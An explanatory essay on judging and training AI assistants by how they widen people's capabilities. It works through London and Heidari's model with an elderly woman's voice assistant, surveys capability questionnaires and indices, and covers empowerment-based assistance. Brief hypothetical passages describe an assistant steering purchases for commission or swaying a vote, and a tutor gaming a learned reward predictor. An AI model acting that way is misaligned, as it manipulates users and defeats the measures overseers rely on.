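Unlimited access to an AI adviser left the weaker businesses in Kenya worse off, so counting accounts or messages cannot show a city whether its residents have gained anything. The city could instead aim to expand what residents are able to do, but almost any product would meet that aim, because almost any product lets somebody do something new. A usable standard has to specify whose options matter, which ones, how much of each is enough, and what the system must not take away.

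### A model of what a person can reach

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a mathematical model that makes these questions precise. It describes one person at one moment. The vector *x* lists her resources, such as money, a home, information or an AI system, and *X* is the set of all such vectors she could really obtain. The vector *c* lists her personal characteristics, such as eyesight and literacy, and *s* lists social conditions, such as bus routes and norms about how to dress for work. Between them, *c* and *s* cover what Sen calls conversion factors. A pattern of use *f*, from a set *F*, is one way of putting resources to use. Together these give a vector of functionings:

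*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

The person's freedom *Q* is the set of every *b* within her reach:

*Q* = {*b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X*}.

She can choose *x* and *f*, but when she chooses she has to take *c* and *s* as they are. Over the years she may change both, for example by learning to read or moving to another town.

Much of *Q* is trivial, so London and Heidari pick out two parts of it. The first concerns basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's list of ten. A function *r* rates each *b* on every basic capability, and θ sets the minimum acceptable level for each capability. *Q*∗, which they call the person's real freedom, is the part of *Q* that meets every minimum.

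The second part concerns her own idea of a good life. A function *v* gives each *b* a separate rating for each of her life goals, such as career and family. These ratings reflect her considered values, while another function, *u*, covers passing wants. One option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of options in *Q* that no other option in *Q* beats.

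In the table, a prime marks a set after the AI system has affected it. The symbol ⪰ means "at least as high on every dimension", and ≻ means "at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one". The subscript θ means that the comparison must take the minimums into account.

| Condition | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| First necessary condition | If *Q*∗ was not empty, *Q*∗′ is not empty |
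| Second necessary condition | For every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), some *b*′ in *Q*′ has *v*(*b*′) ⪰ *v*(*b*) |
| Sufficient: improving real freedom | For every *b* in *Q*∗, some *b*′ in *Q*∗′ has *r*(*b*′) ⪰<sub>θ</sub> *r*(*b*), and for at least one *b* in *Q*∗, some *b*′ in *Q*∗′ has *r*(*b*′) ≻<sub>θ</sub> *r*(*b*) |
| Sufficient: advancing life plans | *Q*′ differs from *Q*. For every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), some *b*′ in *Q*′ has *v*(*b*′) ⪰<sub>θ</sub> *v*(*b*), and for at least one such *b*, some *b*′ in *Q*′ has *v*(*b*′) ≻<sub>θ</sub> *v*(*b*) |

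A system may affect someone only if it meets the necessary conditions. It must leave her some way of living above every minimum, and for each of her best options it must leave one at least as good by her own values. Meeting either sufficient condition makes the effect a meaningful benefit, which London and Heidari call assistance. A smart speaker that saves people from fetching their phones to play music usually meets neither sufficient condition, although it adds something to *Q*.

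The condition on real freedom has two problems that need fixing before anyone could hold a team to it. Suppose a person already has two options above the minimums, one healthier than the other. If the comparison counts that difference, a system that changes nothing meets the condition, because one of her old options beats the other. And if she had no option above every minimum, *Q*∗ was empty, so the second clause fails however much the system helps her. Yet London and Heidari regard lifting someone above a minimum as the most significant kind of benefit. The second clause avoids both problems if it requires *Q*∗′ to contain at least one option that nothing in *Q*∗ equals or beats.

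### An older woman and her voice assistant

Suppose Fay is 82, lives alone and has begun to forget things. She loves having friends to dinner, but planning meals and keeping track of the shopping have become hard. London and Heidari discuss a similar case. Fay's *x* includes her pension, her kitchen and now a voice assistant. Her *c* includes good hearing and a weakening memory, and her *s* includes a shop that delivers. One pattern of use is to have the assistant plan the week's meals, keep the shopping list and talk her through each recipe. Another is to use it only as a radio.

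Health is the only basic capability she is in danger of losing, and its minimum score is 5. Her life goals are meals with friends and privacy. The scores, out of ten, are invented.

| What Fay does | Health | Meals with friends | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats ready meals | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Cooks unaided | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Cooks with the assistant | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Cooks with an assistant that reports to her son | 7 | 9 | 3 |

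Before the assistant arrives, *Q* contains the first two rows. Only ready meals meet the minimum for health, so they make up *Q*∗. Cooking unaided is the only option in *M*(*Q*, *v*), because it is better for Fay's friendships and no worse for her privacy. She therefore prefers an option below the minimum, which the model allows.

The ordinary assistant adds the third row. It meets both necessary conditions, advances her life plans and improves her real freedom, since her best acceptable option now gives 7 for health instead of 6.

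Now suppose her son sets the assistant to report everything it hears, whatever she is doing. Her privacy falls to 3 under every option. The system still meets the first necessary condition and improves her real freedom. But it fails the second necessary condition, because no option now gives her at least the 5 for friends and 6 for privacy she had when she cooked unaided. A system that added up her two goals would accept the change, since 9 + 3 is more than 5 + 6, but London and Heidari do not let anyone make that trade for her.

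One remedy is to let Fay turn off the reporting and keep everything else. The third row is then available to her again, and the system passes.

### When help turns into control

A helper assists a person by supporting goals that she herself values. London and Heidari describe five wrongs by how each departs from this, and one assistant could be involved in all five.

| Wrong | How it departs from assistance | In Fay's case |
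|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone limits her choices for her own good without sufficient justification | Her son has the assistant report on her because he values her safety above her privacy |
| Coercion | Someone uses force or a threat that they have no right to make | He says he will stop paying for her groceries if she turns the reporting off |
| Deception | Someone steers her by controlling what she knows | He hides the reporting from her |
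| Exploitation | Someone steers her for their own or a third party's material gain | The company has the assistant push groceries that earn it a commission |
| Domination | Someone has enough power to get the choice they want from her, whatever she values | The company uses its control over the news she hears to steer her vote |

Coercion and deception are means that people can use for her supposed good or for their own profit. Domination is the broader category, and London and Heidari count unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of it. Most of these wrongs shrink or worsen *M*(*Q*, *v*) and so violate the second necessary condition, and the most serious also violate the first.

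Exploitation fits the formulas least well. A person may accept an unfair offer freely and with full knowledge of its terms, and end up better off, so no capability set has shrunk. London and Heidari reply that Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal, and that an unfair deal takes a person below the minimum for that capability. This may be right, but then somebody has to judge what is fair before applying the formula.

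Paternalism can be justified. In one adapted example, a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. Four conditions must all hold: the friend knows what the man would choose on reflection, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the burden of being pulled off is no greater than the risk of going the wrong way. An assistant will seldom meet the third condition, because it can usually just tell the person the missing fact. The more promising cases are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as a filter that Fay installs on a clear-headed day to cut off scam callers.

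### From the model to a requirement

*CARE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging tools that give information on sexual and reproductive health, suggests that a team start with a goal for people's wellbeing and work backwards. The team then names the functionings that goal involves, the capabilities behind them, the conversion factors that determine who has those capabilities, and finally the resource it will build. For Fay, the goal is to keep living at home in her own way, and the functionings are eating well and having friends to dinner. The conversion factors include her memory, her hearing and the shop's deliveries, and a team that started with the device would probably consider her memory last.

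The resulting requirement might say that after two weeks with the system, using only their voice to control it, people over 75 who live alone with mild memory loss must be able to plan, shop for and cook three meals a week on a basic pension. They must also be able to turn off reporting to relatives without losing any other function, and must get six months' notice before the service ends. The notice matters because, as London and Heidari note, relying on a system for something essential makes people vulnerable to its faults. A team can fail each of these requirements, and a failure would show which people the system is failing to serve.

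Conversion factors are easy to leave out. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) notes that people tend to write about what is unusual and rarely state the constraints they live with every day. A stateless person may risk detention by contacting the police, and someone six hours from the nearest clinic may be unable to seek care. A team that relies on what users type will therefore miss many of the reasons its advice is useless to them.

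An audit can look for such gaps inside a system. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* asks which conversion factors people need to benefit, and how the design accounts for them. It proposes an audit with four steps. The developers document how they built the system. Software flags passages in the documentation that deal with conversion factors or take them for granted. Ethicists or social scientists then study those passages, and finally they meet the developers to change the design.

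The paper illustrates this with an imaginary tool that picks diabetes patients to receive healthy meals. The developers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, but homeless patients do not. They might leave out scanned records because these are full of errors, and so exclude patients from underserved areas. They might also judge success by patients' own glucose tests, which require knowledge that few people have.

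The audit uses software only to find passages and leaves the judgement to people. London and Heidari would presumably approve, because they intend their model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, not as a way to automate compliance. They warn that engineers may be tempted to put it into code anyway, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries. One difficulty is that a real *Q* has more options than anyone could list, whereas Fay's table has only four rows. The model also treats *v* as fixed, so it cannot be used to judge whether the city's tutor wronged Eli when its ghostwriting changed what he wanted.

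### Who chooses the capabilities

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities and does not allow one to be traded for another. A fixed list helps to catch omissions. *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI* (2021) compared the list with papers from a 2020 symposium on AI and human-robot interaction. Most of the papers had no explicit motive related to a capability on the list, and those that did focused on a few, such as safety, social contact, education and health. The paper suggests that this may reflect the researchers' own values and experience.

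Capability-sensitive design builds Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities into engineering practice. According to *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026), Jacobs developed it from value-sensitive design, in which engineers work from the values of the people a technology affects. Value-sensitive design has no concrete procedure for turning values into design requirements, and it does not settle which values deserve support. Jacobs uses Nussbaum's list to settle this for technologies concerned with health and wellbeing. London and Heidari regard their model as a complement to her method, which provides procedures for finding out what people need.

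Sen would leave the choice of capabilities to public reasoning. Robeyns explains in *Critiques and Debates* that Sen objects only to using one list for every purpose, not to choosing capabilities. Robeyns agrees that the choice depends on the purpose, and reports that others have suggested starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Choosing capabilities by purpose suits AI well, because a tutor and a medical assistant need different standards.

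Lundgard applies Sen's idea to machine learning in a five-step participatory process and allows parts of the resulting measure to be qualitative. A standard for Fay's assistant could therefore include her friends' account of their evenings as well as a count of meals.

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail how people would take part. Developers would identify everyone the project affects, pay them for their time, and give their representatives the power to end the project. The participants would say which functionings they want and which matter most to the most vulnerable among them. They would also look for "fertile" functionings, which help to secure others, as reading helps people to find work. The community would later judge whether the project had succeeded. Some of the researchers helped to run workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai for health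 officials, non-profits and engineers. The workshops revealed needs that the engineers alone would have missed.

Bondi and colleagues deliberately avoid yes-or-no questions, because a checklist can let a project gain approval too easily. But a system can fail a standard only if the standard includes some yes-or-no questions. It would be sensible to use open questions when choosing the capabilities and definite tests after that.

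London and Heidari say little about whose interests come first. They suggest that developers could judge a mass-market product against the common or average life plans of its users. They recognize the risk that this helps people who are already privileged. It could also leave out anyone whose plans are unusual.

### What anyone has tried so far

Nobody seems to have published a case in which an AI system in everyday use had to meet a capability standard and passed or failed. The closest is Zhong and colleagues' study of three existing tools: a simple chatbot called Layla's Got You, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Google Search. The researchers took 369 common questions about sexual and reproductive health, which experts had already answered, and sorted them into 11 categories by the capabilities they involved. The study used eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, leaving out play and relations with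 other species. Twelve people aged 18 to 62 then took part in the evaluation.

A tool's format, its tone and the way it organised its sources each widened some participants' capabilities and narrowed others'. The effects also varied with people's profession, gender identity and experience of AI. An average score for accuracy or ease of use would have hidden these differences.

The study shows that researchers can use capabilities to evaluate products that people already use. It had twelve participants, so it cannot show how common each effect is, and it did not test whether anyone later got care they would otherwise have missed. Evidence on capability-sensitive design is also limited, because little research has put it into practice.

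### Paternalism, thresholds and deadlock

Critics can object that a list of capabilities tells people how to live. Defenders usually answer that a standard secures options that people are free to decline. Fay may keep cooking unaided, even though this puts her below the minimum for health, as long as she has an acceptable alternative. London and Heidari use the same reasoning to defend a person who works long hours for the love of the job.

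This answer is good in principle but hard to follow in practice, because meals cooked are much easier to count than meals Fay could have cooked. A team that has to report the count may design an assistant that nags her. Her son could also abuse the distinction between considered values and passing wants by saying that the real Fay values safety and that her wish for privacy is a passing mood. The third condition for justified paternalism blocks this, because he has plenty of time to tell her about the risks and let her decide.

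The objection that thresholds are arbitrary has more force. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* says it is unclear what level Nussbaum has in mind. A sharp cut-off also has odd effects. An assistant that lowered the best health score Fay could reach from 9 to 5 would pass the first necessary condition, but one that lowered it from 5 to 4.9 would fail. London and Heidari accept that this condition is weak and rely on the second to catch large losses above the minimum.

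Teams can make the threshold less arbitrary by tying it to something people recognise. In the diabetes example, the minimum could be a nutritious meal every day for everyone. A team can also test its design against several thresholds. The exact number does not matter if the design passes at every plausible threshold, but the public should know if it passes only at the lowest.

London and Heidari let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, because a profound disability can make some levels impossible to reach. A team whose product works badly for blind users could then propose a lower minimum for them instead of fixing the product. The standard should therefore allow a lower minimum only where no available change to resources or surroundings would let the person reach the usual one.

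Finally, participants may not agree. Bondi and colleagues reject a simple vote, since a majority might choose to build a polluting factory next to the people it would harm. They prefer moderated discussion to find decisions everyone can reasonably accept, and mention vTaiwan, a programme that has used online tools to find common ground on legislation. If differences remain, they would rather end a project early than invest in it further. For example, a community that finds elephant hunting acceptable may not want an AI system for catching poachers.

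Ending a project is a reasonable response when the system is optional and new. But this keeps the status quo, which suits some people better than others, and a community cannot easily end a system that millions already use. Many disagreements don't need a common answer. Fay can turn reporting off while her neighbour, who is afraid of falling, leaves it on. Shared decisions are harder, such as where to put a clinic or what a school's only tutor should teach. Bondi and colleagues would not sacrifice one person's basic entitlements to raise overall welfare, which rules out some options but does not help when two groups both have basic entitlements at stake. For those cases, the participants should settle before they start who will decide if they cannot agree, and when to review that decision.

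## Measuring what people are able to do

If a city requires its voice assistant to leave people like Fay able to cook three meals a week, the city has to find out whether they can. A record of what Fay eats doesn't show what she could have cooked. In a simulation, the programmer knows what each person could have done. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* represents a simulated person's capabilities as a set of possible and impossible actions. With real people, researchers have to ask about the options people didn't take, infer them, or have people try them.

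### Asking people what they can do

Health economists often use the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire with one question on each of five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Researchers chose these five after interviewing British adults about what mattered most to them, according to *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing in the first year*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each area, people choose one of four statements. For autonomy, these range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. A formula turns the five answers into a score between 0 and 1.

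This method assumes that people know their own options and realise that the questions are about options. To check this, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues had 34 British adults think aloud while they answered (*Can capabilities be self-reported?*, 2013). They found problems in 16 of the 170 answers, about the same rate as for a standard health questionnaire. The word "can" caused some of these problems. One man thought a question about how much love he could have might be about whether he was worthy of it.

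People also disagreed about what counts as a limit. Some treated family commitments as a constraint on their independence and others as a choice. Some thought about the present and others about their potential. Nussbaum separates internal capability, which depends only on the person's own condition, from combined capability, which also depends on outside circumstances. If Ben answers in terms of internal capability, he will report no change when the city makes its tutor work with his screen reader, even though he can now learn twice as fast. Anyone asking him would have to specify which circumstances to consider.

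Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, tested whether people distinguish what they can do from what they do. He asked 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis both versions of each question, side by side. The two answers matched 86% of the time. Capability was higher in 12% of cases, and in 2% people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is impossible. About a third of people reported being able to do more than they did in at least one area, most often achievement.

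Asking people what they are able to do, rather than what they do, could change what a city pays for. Graduates reported about the same functionings as everyone else but higher capabilities, whereas health made relatively more difference to functionings. Al‐Janabi suggests that spending on education may therefore look better if the aim is capability, and spending on health care if it is functioning. However, graduates may just be better at telling the two questions apart. He also did not ask why people's answers differed, so we cannot tell who had chosen to do less and who felt held back. He helped develop the ICECAP-A, so a check by someone else would be useful.

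The answers are also somewhat unstable. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014), 187 people answered the ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, and said nothing had changed in between. Even so, 84% changed at least one answer, compared with 38% on a health questionnaire. The reliability of the total score was 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.83 for the health questionnaire. The health questionnaire looks steadier partly because it is less sensitive. It offers three answers per question instead of four, and 35% of people got the best possible score both times, so no improvement in their lives could have raised it. Only 3% got the best possible score both times on the ICECAP-A.

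### How large a change has to be

The OxCAP-MH is a longer questionnaire for people with severe mental illness. It has 16 questions, such as "Are you able to meet socially with friends and relatives?", and covers safety, housing, discrimination and influence over local decisions. Some questions are about functionings, such as how often the person has lost sleep over worry. Scores run from 0 to 100.

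*Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement* (Vergunst, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2017) calculates how far a person's score must move before it probably reflects a real change. The typical error in one score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). At the start of the study, the standard deviation was 13.8 and the reliability 0.78, which gives an error of 6.5 points, and the error was the same a year later. A change in score combines the errors in both measurements, so its typical error is √(6.5² + 6.5²), or about 9.2 points.

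Vergunst and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that a change of more than 9.2 points is unlikely to be measurement error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 32% of patients would have a score change that large even if nobody's life had changed, and 36% of the 104 patients did. With a stricter threshold of 18 points, we would expect 5% by chance, and 12% exceeded it. Some patients' lives probably did change, but the scores are a poor guide to which patients those were.

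Researchers usually validate these questionnaires by comparing them with other questionnaires. An Austrian study, *Measuring broader wellbeing in mental health services*, found that seven OxCAP-MH questions grouped statistically with a standard set of health questions and the other nine grouped separately, which suggests that the questionnaire measures more than health. A Dutch study, *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities*, compared the ICECAP-A with questions about health and about people's confidence in their own abilities. Neither comparison shows whether people can actually do what they say they can.

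Vergunst and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between OxCAP-MH scores and an objective index of patients' employment, housing and social contacts. They had expected a weak correlation because the index leaves out how patients see their lives. But having a home and a job affects what a person can do, so a stronger correlation would have been more encouraging. Almost none of these patients had paid work, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

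Sen's worry about adaptation applies to capability questions too, though perhaps less than to others. In the think-aloud study, a 77-year-old who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility because he compared himself with people his age. On the ICECAP-A, older people reinterpreted "achievement" to mean family, hobbies or health, but the researchers did not think these people had lowered their standards. The researchers suggest that people might find concrete questions easier still, such as "are you able to walk to the shops?" The city could ask Fay whether she would be able to cook lunch for two tomorrow.

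### Asking why people do not do something

Another approach is to ask people what they do and, if they do not do something, why not. Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, wrote more than 60 questions based on Nussbaum's list and put them to 1,048 British adults. The table shows how they interpreted some of the answers.

| Question | Reason that counts as lacking the capability | Reasons that count as having it |
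|---|---|---|
| Do you eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week? | Cannot afford it | Is vegetarian, dislikes it, or has no time to prepare it |
| Do you have a week's holiday away from home each year? | Lack of money | Lack of time, or did not want one |
| Do you meet friends or family for a drink or meal each month? | Lack of money | Lack of time, or chooses not to |

This handles the vegetarian and the hermit well, but it treats lack of time as a choice. If an assistant took over a carer's paperwork and gave her an evening a week to see friends, her score would not change, because the survey already counted her as able to see them. Another question asks whether anything prevents people from moving home, and the survey counts people as able to move even if the council is unlikely to rehouse them. A city could easily correct this by recording money, time, disability, fear and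 other people's permission as separate barriers, which would also show it which barrier to remove.

Adaptation is harder to correct for. A person who gave up hope of a holiday years ago may truthfully say he does not want one, and the survey will count him as free to go. Others may say they are not interested because they are embarrassed to admit they are poor.

To validate the survey, Anand and colleagues tested whether its capability indicators were associated with life satisfaction, and 17 were. About three in 60 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so there is probably a real link. But the researchers dropped weak indicators step by step, which makes it easier for the rest to pass. Satisfaction is also an odd standard, because capability scores that simply matched it would have the same fault that led Sen to look for another measure.

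### Inferring capability from behaviour

Economists also estimate capability as a hidden variable, which they can't observe directly but which affects several things they can. Suppose a city records three signs of literacy: whether residents can read a bus timetable in a short test, how many forms they complete without help, and how many library books they borrow. Economists assume that each sign equals literacy multiplied by a weight, called the sign's loading, plus unrelated noise. If literacy and the signs are all standardized, the correlation between two signs is the product of their loadings.

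If the correlation is 0.56 between timetables and forms, 0.48 between timetables and books, and 0.42 between forms and books, the loading of the timetable test is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42), or 0.8. The loadings of forms and books are 0.7 and 0.6. The city can then estimate each resident's literacy by combining the signs, giving the most weight to the timetable test. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (Krishnakumar, 2007) extends this kind of model to several capabilities that affect one another, and *Estimating Basic Capabilities* (Krishnakumar and Ballon, 2008) applies one to Bolivia.

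The main assumption is that the signs rise and fall together because of capability, but the cause could also be taste. Someone who reads well but dislikes reading may borrow no books and leave forms to her husband, and the model will underestimate her literacy. A good statistical fit does not rule this out. Adding tests that depend little on taste, such as the timetable test, helps more than adding more records of behaviour.

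Nobody can check the estimates against real people's capability sets, so *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models* runs the statistical model on data from simulated people who have different capability sets and make different decisions. This is a sensible test because the simulated people's capability sets are known, but a method that passes it could still fail with real residents who make decisions differently.

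### Counting deprivations

Once a city has measured each capability, it may want a single figure for the whole population. The Alkire–Foster method, named after the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, counts each person's deprivations. It sets a minimum for each capability, below which a person is deprived of it, and the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. *A Capability-Based Index of Women's Well-Being in Assam, India* (2026) uses the method with eleven indicators, including mobility, sleep and exposure to violence.

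Suppose a city tracks five capabilities for ten people and counts anyone who lacks at least two as poor. Four people are poor, lacking 2, 3, 2 and 5 capabilities, and the other six lack none. The index is the total number of capabilities the poor lack divided by the largest number all ten people could lack, which is 50, so it is 12/50, or 0.24. This equals the share of people who are poor (0.4) times the average share of capabilities those people lack (0.6).

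Unlike a simple count of poor people, the index falls when the worst-off person gains one capability. But an AI system that tried to lower the index would still neglect that person. If it relieves one deprivation for someone who has two, that person stops counting as poor, and both deprivations drop out of the index. The last column of the table shows a variant that squares each poor person's share of deprivations and then averages over all ten people.

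| Change | Index | Squared version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.168 |
| One person goes from 2 deprivations to 1 | **0.20** | 0.152 |
| One person goes from 3 to 2 | 0.22 | 0.148 |
| One person goes from 5 to 4 | 0.22 | **0.132** |

If the system could relieve only four deprivations, it would lower the ordinary index most by lifting the first three people out of poverty and leaving the fourth, who is worst off, deprived of everything. The index would fall to 0.10. Relieving four of the worst-off person's deprivations instead would lower it only to 0.14.

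A system could also do harm without changing the index. If each of the six people who are not poor lost one capability, the city would have 18 deprivations instead of 12, but the index would still be 0.24. Counting everyone with at least one deprivation would reveal this loss. One reason for the higher cutoff, though, is that a single missing functioning may be a choice or a survey error.

Squaring the shares and lowering the cutoff to one would remove both faults. Helping the worst-off person would then lower the index by 0.036, compared with 0.012 for helping someone with two deprivations. But if helping the worst-off person cost more than three times as much, the system would still lower the index more for the same money by helping the person with two deprivations.

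### Testing for skill loss and dependence

Having people try something is a more direct way to find out whether they can do it. Suppose researchers ask 100 residents who have never applied for a bus pass online to complete a practice application, and 70 succeed. At least 70 were therefore able to apply, which a record of past applications would not have shown. The other 30 may have been unable to, or may not have tried very hard.

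This approach suits AI because researchers can take the assistant away and test what people can do without it. None of the capability questionnaires described above includes a question about AI, but some recent studies of assistants measure skill, agency or dependence. Cruces and colleagues, for example, tested people again without the assistant they had just used. A city would have to repeat such a test after months of use to detect skill loss.

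Suppose a tutor ghostwrites letters for learners who could write 6 out of 10 kinds of letter in January. In June they can write 9 with the tutor and 4 without it. Similar learners whom the city randomly assigned to have no tutor can write 7. The tutor's users can write two fewer kinds on their own than in January, but the tutor's estimated effect is a loss of three, because they would probably have improved without it.

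The gap between 9 and 4 measures dependence, but a large gap is not always bad. Ben can read almost nothing on a computer without his screen reader, but that is no reason to take it away. The gap matters more when people are likely to lose the tool, when they would suffer badly without it, or when they value the skill itself. Closing the gap would also be a bad target, because a tutor could do it by giving worse help. The city should look separately at what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

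People can also depend on AI emotionally or for making decisions. Fang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about emotional dependence, and Sharma and colleagues had a language model look for conversations in which people handed their decisions to Claude. A transcript shows what the assistant did, which makes the cause easier to identify, but it seldom shows whether the person could still decide alone. Researchers could learn more by removing access for a while. The trial that blocked AI assistants in people's browsers looked at loneliness and social contact, and the same design could show which tasks and decisions people now find difficult without an assistant.

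### Measures for audits and measures for training

A measure used as a training target must meet stricter requirements than one used in an audit. Developers must be able to tell which changes in the measure the system caused, get results soon enough to act on them, and detect small changes. The system must not be able to raise the score without improving what people can do. The measure must also cover people who do not use the system but are affected by it.

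| Method | Attribution | Speed | Small changes | Resistance to manipulation | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what people can do | Needs a control group | Weeks or months | Visible in large groups only | Low, since a system can talk people into better answers | Yes, if surveyed |
| Asking why not | Needs a control group, but identifies the barrier | Weeks or months | Poor, since each answer is yes or no | Low, for the same reason | Yes, if surveyed |
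| Hidden-variable estimate | Needs a control group | Fast if it uses existing records | Depends on the signs | Low, since a system can produce the signs | Only those with records |
| Alkire–Foster index | Needs a control group | As slow as its data | Misses changes that cross no cutoff | Low, since a system can favour people near the cutoff | Yes, if surveyed |
| Unaided test | Needs a control group | Hours for a skill, months for its loss | Good for narrow skills | Fairly high if outsiders set secret tasks | Yes, if tested |

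All five methods are good enough for an audit if the city assigns access at random and somebody independent collects the data. Noise in individual scores matters much less in a large group. If errors are independent, the 9.2-point error in one patient's change on the OxCAP-MH shrinks to 0.09 points in an average of 10,000 people. The effects of access may also be small. *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion*, a systematic review, includes a study of 357 adults with knee pain. Among those whose health improved over six months, the average ICECAP-A score rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

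Reaching everyone is a harder problem. In the trial that supplied Vergunst and colleagues' data, 11% of all patients were homeless, but only 2% of those who completed the questionnaire were. An audit can miss the people with the fewest options in the same way. When people cannot answer, researchers can ask others to answer for them. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* examines how far several of these answers about the same person differ. An audit should also look for capabilities that nobody wants to expand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ability to commit violence is a capability too, in the neutral sense of the word. An assistant that helps a swindler write convincing letters expands what he can do, and people like Fay bear the loss.

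An audit that combines methods is less likely to produce misleading results. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, gives the example of a study that compares school attendance records with spot checks and a survey of parents about barriers to attendance. The city could compare the tutor's logs with unaided tests and ask learners what still stops them from using what they have learned. If it did not survey people before the launch, it could later ask them to describe their lives at that time, as the pandemic study did for the months before and during the first lockdown. However, their memories may be unreliable.

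Using the questionnaires for training is much harder. Suppose the tutor sends a learner 500 messages between two surveys. Even if her capability score rises, nobody knows which messages helped, and for one person the rise may well be noise. A developer could train a model to predict the scores from conversations, but the tutor could then exploit the predictor's errors, as with predicted wellbeing. The questionnaires are therefore suitable for choosing between two versions of an assistant but not for rewarding its individual replies.

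Unaided tests come closest to a usable training target, at least for narrow skills. The city could reward the tutor when its learners do well on fractions problems that an outside examiner draws at random and the tutor has never seen. Other people can repeat the test, which partly answers the objection Lundgard describes, that the public cannot verify a capability measure. But this reward would also encourage the tutor to neglect everything outside the test. A learner who passed in fractions might have lost the confidence to study alone, and only a broader audit would detect that.

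## Training an assistant to widen one person's options

A questionnaire or an unaided test gives a developer one score after weeks of use, but training an assistant requires a score for each of its actions. Some machine learning researchers use a model of the person's actions and their effects to calculate a score called empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much those actions influence which future states occur. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants.

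### Influence in bits

Suppose Fay's voice assistant understands four commands, which play the radio, phone her son, read out a recipe and order groceries. The mutual information between her action *A* and the resulting state *S* is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*S*) is how uncertain an observer is about the result before hearing Fay's command, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is how uncertain the observer remains afterwards. If Fay uses the commands equally often and they always work, the observer starts with four equally likely results, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, and ends with none, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

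Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce. Here, using every command equally often produces the most, so Fay's empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose the assistant mishears her 30% of the time, doing each of the other three things 10% of the time. The observer still starts with 2 bits of uncertainty but is left with −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.36 bits after hearing the command. Fay's empowerment falls by 68%, to 0.64 bits, even though she still gets what she asked for 70% of the time.

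*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment depends on potential actions, not actual ones. Some recent methods instead use "effective" empowerment, the mutual information for the person's actual behaviour.

| Fay's situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Commands work, and she uses them equally | 2 bits | 2 bits |
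| The assistant mishears 30%, and she uses them equally | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Commands work, and she asks for the radio 85% of the time and the others 5% each | 2 | 0.85 |
| Commands work, and she only ever asks for the radio | 2 | 0 |
| Every command plays the radio | 0 | 0 |

### Clearing the way

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed giving an artificial agent the goal of increasing its own empowerment, a measure of its influence, so that designers would not have to write a new utility function for every case. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used the empowerment of the person the agent is helping. The assistant's reward is *R* + *c* × *E*, where *R* covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, *E* is the person's empowerment and *c* is a weight.

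Du and colleagues first tested this in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human in the centre and the assistant could move the blocks. The usual approach is to infer the human's goal from their movements. When an assistant using this approach had only two possible goals on its list and one was correct, the human always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the human succeeded only 55% of the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the human always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues accept that inferring goals works better when the list is short and correct.

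The researchers then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could adjust the player's controls but could not see the site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and gave the copilot an extra reward based on how widely the end points varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. The copilot helped mostly by steadying the craft. Players also reported more control over the craft, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for asking several questions. When *c*, the weight on the extra reward, was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

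### Learning a person's influence from experience

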